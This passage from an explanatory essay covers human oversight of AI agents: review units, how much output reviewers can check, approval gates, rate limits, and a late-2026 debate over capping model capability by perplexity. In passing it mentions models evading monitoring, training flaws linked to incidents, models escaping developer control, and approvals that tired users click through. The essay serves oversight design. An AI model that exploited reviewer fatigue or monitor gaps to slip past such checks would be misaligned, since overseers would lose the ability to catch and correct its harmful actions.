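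Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, so its user has to keep up with a plan already under way. The second is that better explanations and logs will be enough. They agree that these would help, but say a detailed log is of little use to someone too tired to read it. The third is that better training will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that training on users' preferences can't be relied on for this, because people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when such answers make them less critical.

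Their proposals cover both the design of agents and the organisation of work:

- Users write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or choose to work without it.
- The agent asks for approval before consequential actions and, where possible, offers alternatives to choose from.
- It completes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together.
- Software checks whatever doesn't need human judgement.
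- Supervisors take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly work without AI.
- The person who approves the output is not someone who benefits from its approval.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting errors in an agent's output and treating missed ones as a sign that the supervisor needs a break or retraining. Another warning sign is that supervisors spend less time on each review while approving just as much. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to rate employees. They recommend combining several measures, since breaks and rotations still work when the supervisor's judgement has already declined.

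### Smaller units of work

Reviewing an agent's work in smaller units catches mistakes before other work builds on them. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to finish a task, and each step has an independent 2 percent chance of going wrong. The chance of at least one error is 64 percent over the whole task (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), but 18 percent over 10 steps.

The main drawback is the time spent waiting for reviews. In this invented example, each step takes the agent a minute, the supervisor needs 15 minutes in total to read the work, and each review starts 10 minutes after it is requested.

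| | One review at the end | A review every ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's work | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Waiting for the supervisor | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Reading | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Total without an error | 75 minutes | 115 minutes |
| Steps to repeat after an error in step 5 | 46 | 6 |
| Total after an error in step 5 | 145 minutes | 133 minutes |

If nothing goes wrong, the frequent reviews make the task take about 50% longer. If step 5 goes wrong and the supervisor notices at the next review, the reviews save time overall, because the agent has to repeat only 6 steps instead of 46. They save much less when the error happens late in the task. A supervisor who responds immediately removes most of the delay, and an agent with several tasks can work on another one while it waits.

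The units should also make sense on their own, which is why Mitchell and colleagues recommend logical units. Ten steps that end halfway through a database change may be harder to judge than fifteen that complete it.

### A volume that people can review

An agent can write far more than its users can read. The amount it may produce per day without exceeding their capacity is

V = n × h × r ÷ s

Here n is the number of reviewers, h is the hours each can spend on careful review, r is the amount one person can check per hour, and s is the share of the output that needs a person's judgement. If three reviewers each spend two hours a day and check 200 lines of code per hour, they can review 1,200 lines a day. If software can reliably check 60 percent of the code, s is 0.4 and the agent may produce 3,000 lines a day.

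An organisation can measure r by planting errors in the material under review and increasing its volume until reviewers no longer catch enough of them. Asking reviewers how much they can read would probably give too high a figure. If the agent summarises its work to raise r, reviewers are checking the summary and will miss any error it omits, however carefully they read.

This limit leaves much of a fast agent's capacity unused. If the agent in the example could write 12,000 lines a day, the organisation would be using only a quarter of the agent's capacity. At full speed, 4,800 of those lines would need a person's judgement, but the same three reviewers could check only 1,200, leaving 3,600 lines a day that nobody had properly checked. To use more of the agent's capacity, the organisation could hire more reviewers, improve the automatic checks or give the agent work in which errors do little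 harm.

### Which actions need approval

Approval makes the most sense for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse. Mitchell and colleagues mention agents that delete files, make unauthorised payments or publish private data. A company might let an agent read documents and write drafts freely, require approval for payments and messages to customers, and block any change to the agent's own permissions. Software should enforce these rules, because an instruction to the agent works only if the agent follows it.

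The obvious objection is that people will approve requests automatically, in which case a limit on the agent's actions exists only on paper. This is a good argument against asking too often. If g is the share of harmful actions that trigger a request, and d is the share of those that the user rejects, then the approvals stop

g × d

of all harmful actions. Suppose an agent asks about all of its 200 actions a day and the user, who clicks through most of the requests, stops 20 percent of the harmful ones. If it asks about only ten actions, which include 90 percent of the harmful ones, and the user now rejects 70 percent of those, the approvals stop 63 percent (0.9 × 0.7). With the user this attentive, asking about everything would be better only if the short list covered less than about 29 percent of the harmful actions (0.2 ÷ 0.7).

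The figures for d are invented, so the organisation has to measure its own. It can do this by planting requests that users should reject and having the software block them whatever the users answer. If d stays low even with few requests, the organisation should remove the agent's permission to take those actions, since a person who approves everything adds delay but no protection.

Limiting an agent's speed is sometimes more useful than requiring the user's approval. If an agent deletes five files per second and the user needs 40 seconds to notice a mistake and stop it, 200 files will be gone. At one deletion every ten seconds, the user would lose four. Keeping deleted files in a recycle bin for a month would be better still, because the user could restore all 200 without slowing the agent.

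### Limits relative to human ability

The limits described so far apply to how a model is used, but in late 2026 leading AI developers discussed limiting the capability of the models themselves. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the proposal's two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before passing each limit.

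The suggested measure is perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had put forward eight days earlier as OpenAI's chief scientist. It measures how well a model predicts text:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

Here n is the number of pieces of text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If a model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to three successive pieces, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. This means its uncertainty was, on average, the same as if there were four equally likely continuations. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity that developers could not go below.

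Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own results, but sees three drawbacks in using this one as a limit. One is that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for solving problems and completing tasks, and can make it much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

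凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 compared with 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although GPT-4.5 was less capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that someone could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text poorly and could stay within the limit. They still consider a perplexity limit better than nothing and would include it alongside other measures.

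The third objection is that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

A limit on perplexity might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52 percent as fast as the best overall (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If this also holds for the leading companies' unpublished models, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

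Kaplan also proposes tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Of these, the ability to evade monitoring is closest to user competence, because it compares the model with the people and tools that oversee it, whereas perplexity does not depend on how good the overseers are.

Microsoft has proposed a set of priorities for its models instead of a ceiling. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the company published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September and intends it to guide its models from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather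 than work around the rules. These rules could help a user who has set sensible permissions, but they don't help anyone notice a wrong answer that breaks no rule.

### People in general and a particular user

OpenAI wants its first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't say where the threshold should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The result would also depend on which people do the monitoring. A safety team with special monitoring software might catch 95 percent of an agent's harmful actions, while an office worker using the same agent catches 20 percent. The agent would pass a test with the safety team even though the office worker couldn't supervise it safely.

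The study by Bean and colleagues shows how large this difference can be. Its participants used models that were far from superintelligent, and any reasonable limit relative to human ability would have allowed them. But the models were poorly suited to people who had a medical problem and did not know which symptoms to mention.

A student could safely use a model that finds mathematical proofs no human could have found, if a simple, reliable program checks every step. The student would need to make sure that the program has checked the right statement, but wouldn't need to match the model's ability.

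A limit based on what people in general can understand and operate is meant to prevent harm that reaches everyone, such as a model escaping its developer's control. An employer can't provide that protection by training its staff. A limit based on what a particular user can understand and operate has to be set by the organisation that knows the task and can test that user. For an agent, the organisation can set limits for each login, so that a senior accountant may approve payments of up to £10,000, while a new colleague can only ask the agent to prepare them.
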